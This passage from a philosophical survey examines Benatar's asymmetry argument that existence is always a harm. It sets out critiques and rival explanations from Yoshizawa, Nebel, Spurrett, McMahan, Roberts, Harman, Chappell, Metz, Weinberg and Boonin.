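Benatar could reject transitivity, as some philosophers have for other reasons. Bradley thinks it safe to assume that he accepts it, since he doesn't deny it to escape other puzzles about population where doing so would have helped. Someone who rejected it could still choose among never existing, A and B, because neither A nor B is better than never existing. But rejecting it would break the link between how good things are and how they rank, and Benatar relies on this link when he interprets his table.

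He could instead say that painless lives are incomparable with never existing, meaning neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. That solves the problem about equality, since a musical career can be incomparable with each of two legal careers even if one of them pays better. But to solve the problem about A and B, he would have to give up one of the central claims of his view, that never existing is better than a life with 1,000 units of pleasure and 1 of pain.

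### Parts of a life and whole lives

Yoshizawa's dilemma is harder to answer by clarifying what the claim means, because Yoshizawa grants all of Benatar's explicit assumptions, including the person-affecting reading of absent pain. The trouble is that Benatar applies the asymmetry to *parts* of lives, such as pains and pleasures, while the four judgments that support it are about *whole* lives, such as whether there is a duty to create a happy person. To connect the two, we have to evaluate a whole life at some stage, and it matters which.

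Suppose Mira might have a brother, Leo, with 3 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. One way to judge whether existing would harm him is to compare each pain and pleasure with never existing, then add up the results. Each of Leo's pains is a disadvantage and none of his pleasures is an advantage, so existing harms him. By the same reasoning, existing harms Mira too. Benatar reaches his conclusion this way, but people who accept the common judgment about duties think there is a duty not to have Leo and no duty either way about Mira. Comparing first gives a duty not to have either of them. It also implies that we might have reason to be pleased that an island has no happy inhabitants, rather than merely not being sad about it.

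The other way is to add up the good and bad in each life first, then apply the asymmetry to whole lives. Leo's life is bad as a whole and Mira's is good as a whole. The absence of a bad life is good, and the absence of a good life is not bad, so there is a duty not to have Leo, and no duty either to have Mira or to avoid having her. This fits all four judgments, but it no longer implies that Mira's parents harm her. So the asymmetry leads to Benatar's conclusion only when it is applied the first way, which the judgments don't support.

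Benatar suggested replying to Yoshizawa that ordinary people think about procreation imprecisely, and that the asymmetry may explain their rough judgments even if applying it precisely takes us beyond them. This reply has some force. "There is no duty to have Mira" is still true if there is a duty not to have her. That duty conflicts only with the further thought that having her is perfectly all right, which Benatar aims to overturn. Yoshizawa answers that a gap in an explanation is tolerable only if no rival explains the judgments as well, and the asymmetry between whole lives explains them at least as well, with no gap.

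Benatar might also object that the rival explanation only restates what it should explain. He made this objection to Bayne, who had proposed that avoiding a miserable life is good but never getting a happy one is not bad. Yoshizawa thinks the objection is unfair, because Bayne's claim is about what is good and the judgment it explains is about what people ought to do. The objection also fits poorly with Benatar's own method, which uses claims about value to explain judgments about duty. Yoshizawa needs no new principle, because Benatar says that his asymmetry covers harms and benefits of every kind.

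### Can existing be better or worse for someone?

Several of these disputes depend on the older question of whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, sorts the usual answers into two camps. One holds that a good life is better for a person than never existing and a bad life is worse. The other, to which Nebel assigns Broome, McMahan and the philosopher Krister Bykvist, holds that no such comparison is ever true.

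Broome argues that it can't be worse for Leo to exist than never to exist. Otherwise, if he had never existed, that would have been better for him. But if he had never existed, there would have been no Leo for it to be better for. By the same argument, it can't be better for Mira to exist.

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject the first step. They argue that if Leo actually exists, never existing can be better or worse for him, even though it would not have been better or worse for him if he had never existed. When Leo says "it would be better for me never to have lived", he is comparing the two possibilities from within the one where he exists, and it doesn't follow that the comparison would have been true in the other.

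This resembles the second of Lohmar's readings, and it helps Benatar only partly. It allows Leo to say that existence was worse for him, but it also allows Mira to say that existence was better for her. It applies only to people who exist at some point, so it doesn't make the absence of pain good for the people who might have lived on an empty island. In a later paper, *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* (2012), Bradley also argued that creating someone can harm or benefit her.

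Nebel finds both views unsatisfying. If existing is better for Mira, then having her is better for the only person it affects (setting her parents aside). That seems to be a reason to have her, but many people deny that there is such a reason. If nothing can be worse for a person than never existing, it is hard to see how creating someone whose life is nothing but agony wrongs her, though it surely does. So Nebel defends a third view, on which a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is neither better, worse nor equally good. A good life and never existing are incommensurable, like the careers in music and law.

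To explain how this could be true, Nebel starts from conditional desires. A man wants to scratch his nose *if* it itches. He satisfies the desire if he scratches the itch, and the desire is frustrated if he can't reach it. If his nose never itches, the condition fails, which cancels the desire. He has reason to avoid frustration, but the desire doesn't require him to prefer an itch that he scratches to no itch at all. Similarly, a woman who wants her house to go to her children if she dies next week needn't prefer dying and leaving it to them over staying alive.

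Nebel proposes that everything good for a person is good for her only on some condition that requires her to exist. Pleasure, for example, may be good for a being only if that being is or has been conscious, which would explain why nobody regrets, for a rock's sake, that the rock feels no pleasure. On this view, if a person never exists, the conditions are not met and all her goods are cancelled. A life of pure misery is worse than never existing because it frustrates her goods, but a happy life, which satisfies them, is not better than never existing.

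This gives an independent reason to treat the two rows of Benatar's table differently. Nebel supports it with a case about early death. Ziggy is a newly conceived human being and Addie is 20. An asteroid may kill them both tomorrow, and otherwise they will live to 80. If their lives would be happy, many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more years. But if their lives would be miserable, Nebel thinks the asteroid would be better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it would spare him twenty more years of suffering. An early death cancels most of Ziggy's goods because, unlike Addie, he has no plans or abilities for it to frustrate.

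Not everyone shares the judgments about Ziggy and Addie, and Nebel says he has no argument that would persuade someone who rejects his starting points. A hedonist like Jeremy Bentham, who thinks any pleasure is good wherever it occurs, will not accept that its goodness depends on conditions.

Nebel's view may seem to lead straight to Benatar's conclusion. Mira's 3 units of suffering make her life worse than never existing in some respects, and her happiness doesn't make it better in any. Nebel replies that being worse in some respect and better in none does not make something worse overall once some things are incommensurable. Otherwise we get circles. Suppose a couple could have two of three possible children, and the children's lives would go as follows:

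| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Good life | Very good life | Never exists |
| Option 2 | Very good life | Never exists | Good life |
| Option 3 | Never exists | Good life | Very good life |

Option 2 is better than option 1 for Anna and worse for nobody. It isn't worse for Ben because, on Nebel's view, never existing is not worse than a very good life. Likewise, option 3 is better than option 2 for Clara and worse for nobody, and option 1 is better than option 3 for Ben and worse for nobody. If being better for someone and worse for nobody made an option better overall, each option would be worse than one of the others, which can't be right.

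Benatar applies the same rule to the rows of his table instead of to children. Never existing is better in the pain row and not worse in the pleasure row, so he concludes that it is better overall. Whether this is justified depends on what "not worse" means. If it means "exactly as good", the rule holds, but then two painless lives can both be exactly as good as never existing even though one is far better than the other. If it means "incommensurable", the painless lives are not a problem, but the rule fails. Draper, in *Benatar and Beyond*, also accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better.

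## What do judgments about people who never exist show?

Benatar's case for the basic asymmetry rests on four judgments that he expects most people to share. In *Better Never to Have Been* he grants that wide agreement proves nothing, because "the multitude can be and often are wrong". He wants the judgments to be a starting point that appeals even to people who will dislike his conclusion.

The basic asymmetry is a claim about value, but the four judgments are mostly about duties, reasons and feelings. How strongly they support it depends on how much we can infer from such judgments about what is good or bad.

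### The four supporting judgments

Benatar gave each judgment a name in his 2012 reply to critics. Each one contrasts suffering with happiness.

| Benatar's name for the judgment | Suffering | Happiness | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procreational duties | We have a duty not to create people who would lead miserable lives | We have no duty to create people who would lead happy lives | Duty |
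| Prospective beneficence | It is not strange to give a child's future suffering as a reason not to have the child | It is strange to give the benefit to a child as a reason to have the child | Reasons |
| Retrospective beneficence | It makes sense to regret, for a suffering child's sake, having created the child | Nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, having failed to create the child | Emotion |
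| Distant suffering and absent happy people | We are rightly sad for people who suffer far away | We need not be sad about happy people who might have lived on empty islands or planets | Emotion |

The duties in the first row are duties for the sake of the person who would exist. Benatar thinks the burden on parents is not the only reason we have no duty to have happy children. If it were, a couple who could have a happy child without any burden would have a duty to do so. He thinks the child's interests would not create even a weak duty that other considerations could override.

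The lack of a duty to do something is, on its own, little evidence about whether doing it would be good. Most people think it would be good to give a kidney to a stranger, though nobody has to. Someone could likewise think that a happy child would make the world better, though nobody has to have one. Benatar relies on the same distinction between duty and value when he criticises Boonin's explanation of the judgments. He says that some things are good for people although nobody has a duty to provide them, and that locking up murderers may harm them without being wrong. If so, the fact that nobody has a duty to create happy people does not settle whether the absence of their happiness is bad.

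The judgment about reasons bears more directly on value. If it were bad that a child's happiness never came about, that would seem to be a reason to have the child, and giving that reason should not sound strange. Benatar adds that if people had children to benefit them, many would have more moral reason to have more children.

The judgments about regret and sadness bear on value only if the feelings are appropriate. Benatar thinks people who regret not having children are sorry for themselves, because they have missed bearing and raising a child. He doesn't think the regret fails to be for the child's sake because nobody knows who the child would have been. If a scholarship goes unclaimed because a letter got lost, we can regret this for the sake of the student who should have received it, even if we don't know which student that was. We can do so because the student exists, whereas the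 child a couple never had does not.

### What the shmersons add

Benatar's example of the shmersons, who would enjoy putting their fingers in their ears if they existed, bears more directly on the basic asymmetry than the four judgments do. It is about whether the world is worse for lacking their pleasure, while the judgments are about what people should do or feel. But the example can easily be reversed by imagining that shmersons would get a sharp pain whenever they touched their ears. Anyone who finds it bizarre to count the missing pleasure as a loss may find it just as bizarre to count the missing pain as a gain, since the pain would be bad for shmersons and none exist. The reasoning that supports Benatar's claim about absent pleasure therefore seems to undermine his claim about absent pain.

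### Reversing the empty planet

The same difficulty affects the judgment about distant places. Benatar observes that nobody feels sorry for Martians who do not exist and so cannot enjoy life, but we would regret it if Martians existed and were suffering. Kazez (2010), in *Should we aim for extinction*, suggests testing one's own reactions to an empty place, but warns against choosing an island just off Mumbai, because thoughts of overcrowding would prejudice the result by giving a separate reason to be glad that the island is empty.

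Benatar says his case requires us to regret only the suffering in the Martians' lives, not their existence. This makes the judgment easier to accept but the comparison harder to interpret, as setting out all four possibilities shows.

| | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|
| There are Martians | We are glad for them | We are sad for them |
| There are no Martians | We do not mourn the missing happiness | Do we rejoice at the missing suffering? |

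Benatar compares our sadness for suffering Martians with our indifference to the absence of happy ones. These cases differ both in whether they involve suffering or happiness and in whether the Martians exist. If we don't rejoice at the absence of suffering Martians either, we react the same way to absent pain and absent pleasure. We would then be responding to whether there are any Martians, and the example would not support the view that absent pain and absent pleasure differ in value. The judgment about regret has the same structure, because it compares a child who exists with one who does not.

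Benatar raised this objection himself in *Better Never to Have Been*. Very few possible people ever exist, so if absent pain were a cause for joy, we should be overjoyed at the amount that never happens. He replies that joy is the wrong response to look for. The opposite of joy is melancholy, and we usually regret distant suffering without being overcome with melancholy about it. The opposite of regrettable is "welcome", or simply "good", and he thinks anybody who considered the question would have to call the absence of suffering good in this sense.

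The first half of this reply is fair, since people can think something good without feeling much about it. In *Antinatalism*, Maden (2025) imagines millions of Martians in profound suffering and says it is good that no such suffering exists. This is the judgment Benatar needs, and many people would agree with it. But it no longer relies on our feelings about Mars. It directly asserts Benatar's third claim, that absent pain is good, which the judgment about distant places was supposed to support independently.

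We must also ask whether the absence of happiness is an unwelcome feature of never existing. Benatar expects people to say no, but those who agree with Smart that two million happy beings are better than one million will say yes. Our answers may also depend on the order in which we learn things. If astronomers reported that Mars was full of suffering creatures and then withdrew the report, we would be relieved. If they had reported happy creatures, we might be disappointed, though perhaps mostly because we had hoped for neighbours.

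### Spurrett on absent pain

David Spurrett's *Hooray for babies* (2011) makes a version of the reversal argument without using empty planets. Spurrett accepts that an absent pleasure is not bad if nobody exists to miss it, because pleasure is a state of somebody. But pain is a state of somebody too. Killing the poor would in a sense reduce poverty, and a firm that sacked everyone would have no workplace accidents, but people don't mean this when they call reducing poverty or preventing accidents good. Similarly, we want anaesthetists to prevent the pain of surgery without preventing us from existing. So Spurrett thinks the reasons that support Benatar's claim about pleasure count against his claim about pain.

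Benatar's evidence on the other side is that avoiding "bringing a suffering child into existence" is surely better than "not bad". Spurrett thinks this phrase appeals to us for two reasons that Benatar cannot rely on. It suggests a child whose life would contain more pain than pleasure, whereas Benatar's claim has to cover happy children as well. It also suggests a soul that is already suffering and that birth would make worse off. We do sometimes approve of preventing pain by preventing a birth, as when a child would have terrible birth defects, but Spurrett says that in such cases we are judging that the life would be bad on balance. That would explain why we approve when a couple avoid having Leo, with his 3 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, without implying that avoiding Mira's 3 units of suffering is good.

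Spurrett's last example is weaker. A young person dies of a treatable heart attack, and nobody could comfort the family by saying there is "no more pain". Benatar can easily explain this, because the young person existed and death took away decades of good life. Benatar's published reply to Spurrett addresses the extra row Spurrett wanted to add to the table and his doubts about the judgments themselves, but not the argument about absent pain.

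### Are the judgments common, and are they right?

Spurrett was working from Benatar's 1997 paper, which had only the first three judgments, and he rejected all of them.

He denied that the judgment about duties is common. He cited the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply", Catholic teaching on contraception and Mussolini's tax on unmarried men, all of which assume or assert a duty to have children. He didn't believe in such a duty himself, and argued only that if popularity counts as evidence, it counts on both sides. Benatar replies, correctly, that these are not counterexamples, because people who obey God's command have children because God commanded it, and nationalists have them for the nation. Neither group claims that we owe it to the children. Benatar also says that almost all philosophers who have written about future people accept the judgment, but this supports him less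 than it seems to, because some prominent ones now reject half of it.

Spurrett pointed out that many truths are strange, including much of physics. He also doubted that it is strange to give a child's own sake as a reason for creating that child, since people say things like "You would be good parents for that child" to couples who have no such child. Benatar replies that people also speak to the dead in eulogies, which doesn't show that the dead can hear them. He thinks anyone who reflects on this reason will notice something odd about it, even if they can't say what. How many people would notice it is an empirical question, and Benatar offers no figures.

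Benatar claims that people cannot regret, for a child's sake, never having had that child. Spurrett replies that even if everyone who regrets not having children is sorry only for themselves, it doesn't follow that they couldn't be sorry for the children, just as his not standing on one foot doesn't show that he can't. He adds that parents make large sacrifices for their children's sake, so it would be surprising if nobody ever regretted losing the chance. Benatar answers that parents benefit children who already exist, and that it is hard to see how creating a person could benefit them. But the two sides disagree about whether creating somebody can benefit them, so this answer will convince only people who already doubt that it can.

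Brill suggests that perhaps we *should* regret that happy people were not created, which means rejecting the judgments about regret and distant places. He also thinks the burdens of parenthood explain why we feel so little pressure to have children. Benatar replies that these burdens can outweigh a reason to have a child but cannot show that there was no reason. He simply stands by the judgments about regret and distant places.

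Brill's suggestion is less extravagant than it may sound. Benatar says that we can regret distant suffering without being overcome by it, and Brill can likewise say that the absence of happy people is regrettable even though hardly anybody feels sad about it. Still, people usually feel something when they stop to think about suffering in a foreign country, and usually feel nothing when they think about an empty island. This difference favours Benatar, because Brill has to say that the lack of feeling about the island is mistaken.

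### Choosing between possible children

McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill*, says that most secular people in the West accept the procreation asymmetry, but he rejects its claim that there is no moral reason to create a person because they would be happy. He thinks there is such a reason, though it is weaker than the reason not to create an equally badly-off person.

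In his example, a couple are eager to have a child, but the woman has a condition that would leave any child she conceived now with almost no sense of smell, and so less able to enjoy food. If she took a medicine for six weeks first, she would conceive a different child with a normal sense of smell. Most people think she ought to take the medicine. The only predictable difference is that the other child would have more good in its life, so people seem to treat the happiness of a child who never exists as a reason.

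Benatar could try to explain this judgment without giving up his view. He could say that the child who can hardly smell is deprived of a good that other people have, and that this deprivation is a bad thing in the child's life. The explanation would then refer to something missing from an actual life instead of the happiness of the other child. This use of "deprivation" is strained, though, because the parents could not have given this child a normal sense of smell.

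### Would it be bad if there were no future people?

The most widely discussed judgment on the other side is that human extinction would be very bad. Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity died out because people stopped having children, and his summary of his book calls contrary intuitions unreliable. McMahan thinks extinction would be the worst thing that could realistically happen. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, calls this the extinction intuition and examines McMahan's explanation of it.

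McMahan uses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. Roberts adds numbers to illustrate it.

| | Many people refuse the pill | Everybody takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 each | 10 each |
| Very many future people | 10 each | Never exist |

If everybody takes the pill, everyone who ever exists is better off. McMahan still thinks this outcome is worse, and he infers that the reason must involve the people who will never exist. He holds that they matter for their own sakes, not just as contributions to a total, and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. If he is right, Benatar's fourth claim is false, because the absence of those people's happiness is bad even though it deprives nobody.

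Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter and that a happy life is a benefit, but she denies that this is enough to explain the intuition. McMahan also needs to assume that a loss counts against an outcome whether or not the person who suffers it ever exists in that outcome. Roberts instead proposes what she calls the loss distinction thesis, that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it does or will exist there.

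If the couple has Leo, his life is 7 units worse for him than never existing, and that loss counts because he exists in that world. If they don't have Mira, she misses a life worth 7 units, but her loss doesn't count against that world because she never exists in it. In Glover's case, each future person loses 10 units when everybody takes the pill, and none of those losses counts.

Roberts does not share the extinction intuition, so she doesn't try to justify it. She thinks that, other things equal, extinction would be neither better nor worse than survival, provided that no available alternative would make the additional people even better off. She calls this restricted neutrality. Without the proviso, there would be nothing wrong with creating a moderately happy person who could have been much happier. Roberts also disagrees with Benatar, because she finds it highly implausible that having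 a happy third child, without making anyone else worse off, could make things worse.

To make her thesis appealing, Roberts imagines holding a tiny bobcat kitten that will suffer unless she rescues it. Leaving it to suffer is plainly worse than never having bred a kitten. She also doubts that creating another happy kitten, or twenty, could make up for abandoning it. The example is effective against treating the two kinds of loss as equal. It is less effective against McMahan's view that missing happiness counts, but for less. Roberts's main complaint about such views is that their defenders don't say how much less.

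### The distant planet

McMahan has another argument for counting the happiness of possible people. Suppose we could populate a distant planet, and it is statistically certain that a great many of the inhabitants would have good lives and a much smaller number would have bad ones. Roberts assigns these lives values of 10 and −10. If the good lives count for nothing, only the bad ones count, and populating the planet must be wrong. McMahan thinks this can't be right. He warns that the same reasoning might favour human extinction, since some future lives will be bad.

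Roberts agrees that it would be permissible to populate the planet. Her reason is that, from the point of view of each possible person, the chance of a good life is much greater than the chance of a bad one. She does not rely on the happiness of some people making up for the misery of others. She compares the choice with a decision about one's own child, who will have a wellbeing of zero if the parent does nothing. Roberts thinks the parent may take a gamble that will probably improve the child's life greatly but might make it miserable.

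The comparison is imperfect. The parent may well be lucky, and then nobody is miserable, but the people who populate the planet know that some of its inhabitants will be miserable, although they don't know which. Roberts accepts the awkward result that populating the planet is permissible but produces a world, with many happy people and a few miserable ones, that is worse than the one in which the planet stays empty.

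### Comparing empty planets with an empty future

If extinction is bad because possible people would miss out on happiness, it is puzzling that an empty Mars does not trouble us either. One explanation is that extinction seems bad for other reasons. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction*, lists four reasons why extinction might be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer pain or death, and there would be psychological trauma. She takes a contractualist view, on which what is wrong depends on what individuals could reasonably object to, and concludes that only the harms to existing people count. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute her conclusion and a similar one by the philosopher Johann Frick because of what both assume about merely possible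 people.

Benatar could accept several of Finneron-Burns's reasons and still keep his fourth claim, because only the first reason concerns the missing happiness of people who never exist. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, argues that extinction is a poor test of the value of happy lives because people tend to imagine it involving violence, frustrated preferences and violated consent. It proposes imagining a world where everybody freely chooses not to have children. Glover's pill also removes most of these distractions, but Roberts doubts that people can imagine being better off in a world without babies.

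Someone who sets all this aside and still thinks the pill would make things worse disagrees with Benatar's judgment. McMahan regards such conflicts as normal in this area. He calls common intuitions about creating people "deeply confused" and thinks we will have to give some of them up. His own view faces a difficulty, which Roberts quotes from the end of McMahan's paper on extinction. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If the reason to create happy people is strong enough to explain why extinction would be so bad, it also implies a duty to have children far more often than most people will accept.

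## Can the same judgments be explained in another way?

Even if all four of Benatar's supporting judgments are correct, they support the basic asymmetry only if it explains them better than other principles do. If a rival principle explains them just as well without implying that existence is always a harm, Benatar's argument loses its main support.

Benatar himself explains these judgments by what is good or bad. He argues that we have a duty not to create people who will suffer because their suffering would be bad and its absence is good. We have no duty to create happy people because the absence of their pleasure would be bad for nobody. For the same reason, on his view, a child's future happiness is no reason to have the child, and its absence is nothing to regret or be sad about.

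Yoshizawa finds part of this unclear. The happy child's pleasure would still be good, so there might be at least a weak reason to bring it about, even if its absence is not bad. To rule this out, Benatar has to assume that a good thing gives us a reason to create someone only if its absence would be bad. Yoshizawa accepts this assumption for the sake of argument, but calls the link between value and duty in Benatar's argument "primitive".

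### Strong reasons against harm, weak reasons to benefit

Harman (2009) thinks we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker reasons to cause happiness. We already accept this kind of difference outside procreation, where it is wrong to scratch a stranger's car but not wrong to walk past a dirty one without washing it. If the same holds for creating people, we have a strong reason not to have a child who will suffer horribly but only a weak reason to have a happy child, and the burdens of pregnancy and childcare easily outweigh that weak reason.

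Harman also uses this difference to explain why absent pain seems good. A couple act rightly, and avoid causing something bad, when they decide not to have a child who would have suffered horribly. She thinks people may mistakenly infer that the resulting situation has something good about it. A driver who takes a taxi home after drinking acts rightly, but his uneventful ride is no better than any other taxi ride. Benatar can reply that he means only that the ride is better than a crash. Harman can accept that, but she would add that, in the same sense, missing happiness is worse than happiness.

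Benatar regards her explanation as a version of one he had already rejected in *Better Never to Have Been*, that we have duties to avoid harm but none to bring about happiness. He grants that this would satisfy people who think we never have a duty to help anybody. But most people think we ought to help others at least when it takes little sacrifice, as when a child is drowning in a shallow pond, and hardly any of them think we ought to help by creating happy people. The explanation doesn't account for this difference.

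Harman can answer part of this, because she thinks the reasons to benefit people are weak rather than nonexistent. But the other judgments then become harder to explain. Someone who says she bought a house partly because it is near a good bakery has given a weak reason, but not a strange one. If a child's happiness were a weak reason to have the child, citing it should not sound strange either, and we would expect people to feel a little regret about happy children who were never born. Harman's explanation therefore accounts only for a difference in degree, not for the difference in kind that Benatar's judgments describe.

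Yoshizawa also objects that Harman's explanation may itself lead to a form of anti-natalism. Having a child causes both suffering and happiness. Suppose the reason against causing a unit of suffering is five times as strong as the reason for causing a unit of happiness. Mira's 10 units of happiness then give a reason of strength 10 to have her, and her 3 units of suffering give a reason of strength 15 not to. If there were no reason at all to cause happiness, there would be a reason against creating anyone who will feel any pain, and no reason in favour. Harman can avoid this by adding up the good and bad in a life before she applies the difference in the strength of reasons. She probably has whole lives in mind, since she writes about creating somebody who will "suffer horribly", which does not describe Mira.

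### Good, but nobody has to do it

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks it is good and generous to create happy lives, but that nobody is obliged to. In *Against Anti-natalism* he compares having a child to donating a kidney to somebody on dialysis. The donation would do good, but bodies are not public resources, and we normally insist that such gifts be voluntary. On this explanation, people have no duty to have happy children because of what having a child demands of the parents, so the lack of a duty does not show that the child's happiness counts for nothing.

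Benatar replies that we would have no duty to create happy people even if having a child placed no burden on the parents. Ordinary life can't test this, because every real child places a large burden on somebody. Pummer's button, which would create billions of happy people without burdening anyone, does test it. If the burden is the only reason we have no duty, it should be wrong not to push the button, and Pummer thinks it would be. People who think it would be permissible not to push it agree with Benatar. The judgment about duties therefore supports Benatar against Chappell only if people still make it when they imagine creating people without any burden, and many have probably never considered that case.

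Chappell rejects the other three judgments instead of explaining them, and he thinks loss aversion accounts for part of the resistance to his view. He calls being brought into a miserable life an "existential harm" and being brought into a happy one an "existential benefit". Everyone agrees that preventing an existential harm is morally better, even though nobody then exists for whom it is better. Chappell argues that, by the same reasoning, preventing an existential benefit is morally worse, even though nobody then exists for whom it is worse.

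He makes the point with a parody, in which somebody thinks that only benefits matter. She agrees that we should relieve the suffering of people who exist, because relief makes them better off. But if we don't create a person who would suffer constantly, nobody benefits from the avoided suffering, so she sees no reason against creating that person. Nobody would accept this conclusion, although her reasoning has the same form as Benatar's reasoning about pleasure.

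Benatar can reply that most people find the parody absurd but not his own claim. That is fair, since he relies on what people judge. But then the fact that nobody is deprived cannot by itself explain why absent pleasure isn't bad. If it could, the fact that nobody is relieved would show that absent pain isn't good.

Chappell's earlier paper *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2017) attacked the procreation asymmetry directly. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* discusses Chappell's appeal to "awesome, happy, flourishing people" and asks whether these people also go through significant suffering, loss and death. If they don't, the reply argues, our judgment about creating them has limited relevance to real decisions about having children. This is true, but it doesn't weaken the example as a test of Benatar's fourth claim, because imagining lives that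 contain only happiness helps us judge whether missing happiness is bad. The reply also suggests that creating even a perfect life could never be better, for that life's own sake, than not creating it, which Benatar accepts but Chappell's readers may not.

### Lives worth continuing

Thaddeus Metz accepts the judgment about duties but thinks a simpler principle explains it. He proposes that starting a life is permissible if and only if the life would be worth continuing. His principle refers only to the lives that people would lead, whereas Benatar also has to make a claim about the value of never existing.

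Benatar answers that Metz has restated the judgment instead of explaining it. If "worth continuing" means the same as "happy", then the principle amounts to the claim that we must not create miserable people and need not create happy ones. This reading is too generous to Metz, because "permissible" does not mean "optional". Stopping at a red light is permissible but also required. Metz's principle forbids creating miserable people but leaves open whether we have a duty to create happy ones.

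Metz explains the judgments about reasons and regret by calling absent pain "not bad" and absent pleasure "not good" unless someone already exists who could have had it. Benatar finds it hard to see how labels that treat pain and pleasure alike could explain a difference between them. If a child's pleasure would have been good and its absence isn't good, that absence sounds like something to regret. Metz also doesn't explain why we are sad about distant suffering but not about empty islands. Benatar has the stronger argument on all these points.

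Another difficulty comes from comparing starting a life with continuing one. If there is a reason to end a life that is certain to contain nothing but misery as soon as it has begun, there seems to be a reason not to begin it. But there is also a reason to save a good life as soon as it has begun, which by the same logic would be a reason to begin it. Belshaw (2024), in *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry*, notes that this threatens the procreation asymmetry and tries to answer it by arguing that ending a bad life and saving a good one are not equivalent. He concludes that the popular middle position, on which starting good lives is permitted but not required, cannot be defended. He thinks the case for forbidding people to start good lives is stronger than it first appears, though he does not endorse Benatar's version of it.

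### Does a wrong need a victim?

Rivka Weinberg is an unusual critic of Benatar because she thinks his conclusion is probably right, though she says she has yet to find an argument that supports it. Benatar suspects that many people accept the basic asymmetry until they see what it implies and then "scramble desperately" for a way to avoid that conclusion, but that can't be Weinberg's motive.

She explains the judgments by what she calls a "simple and obvious metaphysical fact", that nobody has interests unless they exist at some point. She thinks this fact supports the common moral principle that our obligations are to people who do or will exist. A couple who have an unhappy child have damaged somebody's interests, while a couple who decide against having a happy child have damaged nobody's.

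Benatar objects that Weinberg considers only half the outcomes. He sets out all of them for a miserable child, Sad, and a happy child, Happy.

| Supposed duty | If the couple fulfil it | If the couple break it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to create Sad | Nobody exists whose interests they have advanced | Sad exists, and they have set back his interests |
| To create Happy | Happy exists, and they have advanced his interests | Nobody exists whose interests they have set back |

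The right-hand column fits the judgment about duties, because only breaking the duty not to create Sad can harm somebody. But the left-hand column has the opposite pattern, because only fulfilling the duty to create Happy can benefit somebody. Benatar says that Weinberg's fact and principle give no reason to prefer one column to the other. The basic asymmetry would give a reason, but then Weinberg would be relying on the claim she wants to replace.

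Weinberg can give a reason without it. Duties not to harm people often have nothing in the left-hand column. A woman who decides not to bury broken glass in the sand at a beach has done her duty even if nobody would ever have stepped on it, because burying it might have injured somebody. A duty to create Happy, if it is owed to Happy, would be very odd by comparison. Nobody could ever break it, because if a couple failed to create him, there would be nobody to whom they had owed anything. So the reason to look at the right-hand column comes from what it is to owe somebody a duty.

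But this answer assumes that a wrong needs a victim, which causes trouble in cases like McMahan's. A woman could have a child now who lacks a normal sense of smell, or wait and have a different child who has one. If she doesn't wait, her child has a good life and no grounds for complaint, but most people still think she ought to have waited.

The answer also explains the judgment about reasons less well. We often have reasons to benefit people whom we would not wrong by doing nothing, such as a reason to give a friend a present. Weinberg argues that the foreseeable results of an act can give us a reason not to do it, even if we never do it, so we can take Sad's suffering into account before he exists. Benatar replies that, if so, Happy's happiness can equally be a reason to create him. His reply succeeds here because we can ignore some reasons without wronging anybody.

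Weinberg's metaphysical fact is enough to explain the judgments about regret and distant places. We can regret something for a suffering child's sake, and be sad for people who suffer far away, because the child and those people exist. Benatar concedes that her fact and principle explain some of the judgments, and his detailed objections concern only duties and reasons.

### Boonin's two principles

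David Boonin, whose example of the Lucky Child appeared earlier, agrees with Benatar that the basic asymmetry leads to the conclusion that existence is always a harm. He therefore wants to explain the four judgments without it, and he combines two principles to do so. His Relational Symmetry Principle treats pain and pleasure alike:

- Pain is intrinsically bad, and pleasure is intrinsically good.
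- The absence of a pain is better than its presence if its absence better serves the interests of an actual person. It is also better if the pain would require the existence of somebody who would not otherwise exist, and its absence better serves that person's potential interests.
- The absence of a pleasure is worse than its presence if its presence better serves the interests of an actual person. It is also worse if the absence would mean that somebody who would otherwise exist does not, and the presence of the pleasure better serves that person's potential interests.

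Under his Actual Persons Principle, when we choose between two options, it is prima facie wrong to choose one that results in there being an actual person for whom we have made things worse. An actual person is somebody who exists at some time.

Leo would have 3 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If his parents have him, he is an actual person and they have made things worse for him, so having him is prima facie wrong. Mira would have 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. Not having her is worse according to the Relational Symmetry Principle, but it isn't wrong, because she is never an actual person. Having her is fine too, since it makes things better for her. Boonin gets the ordinary verdict on each child while treating happiness and suffering as equally important. Roberts's loss distinction thesis has much the same structure, but it is about how good outcomes are rather than whether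 acts are wrong.

Benatar calls this response sophisticated but raises several objections. The first concerns the clauses about "potential interests". To apply the Relational Symmetry Principle to a possible child, we must already know whether the child's life would be worth starting. Boonin assumes that Mira's would be, Benatar assumes that it would not, and the principle is compatible with either assumption. Benatar says this begs the question.

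Boonin is offering a rival explanation, so he only needs to account for the judgments. He would beg the question if he used the principle to prove that existence can be a benefit. The judgment about duties is also about "miserable" and "happy" lives, and Benatar doesn't define those terms either. Anybody who can tell that Leo's life would be miserable and Mira's would be happy can apply Boonin's principles.

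Benatar's next objection is stronger. The Actual Persons Principle is about wrongdoing, so it can explain only the judgment about duties. For the other three judgments, Boonin has only the Relational Symmetry Principle, which contradicts them. If the absence of Mira's pleasure is worse than its presence, as that principle implies, there is nothing strange about having her for her own sake. Her parents can regret not having had her even though they did nothing wrong, since people often regret not doing things they had no duty to do. The absence of happy people on a planet would also be sad.

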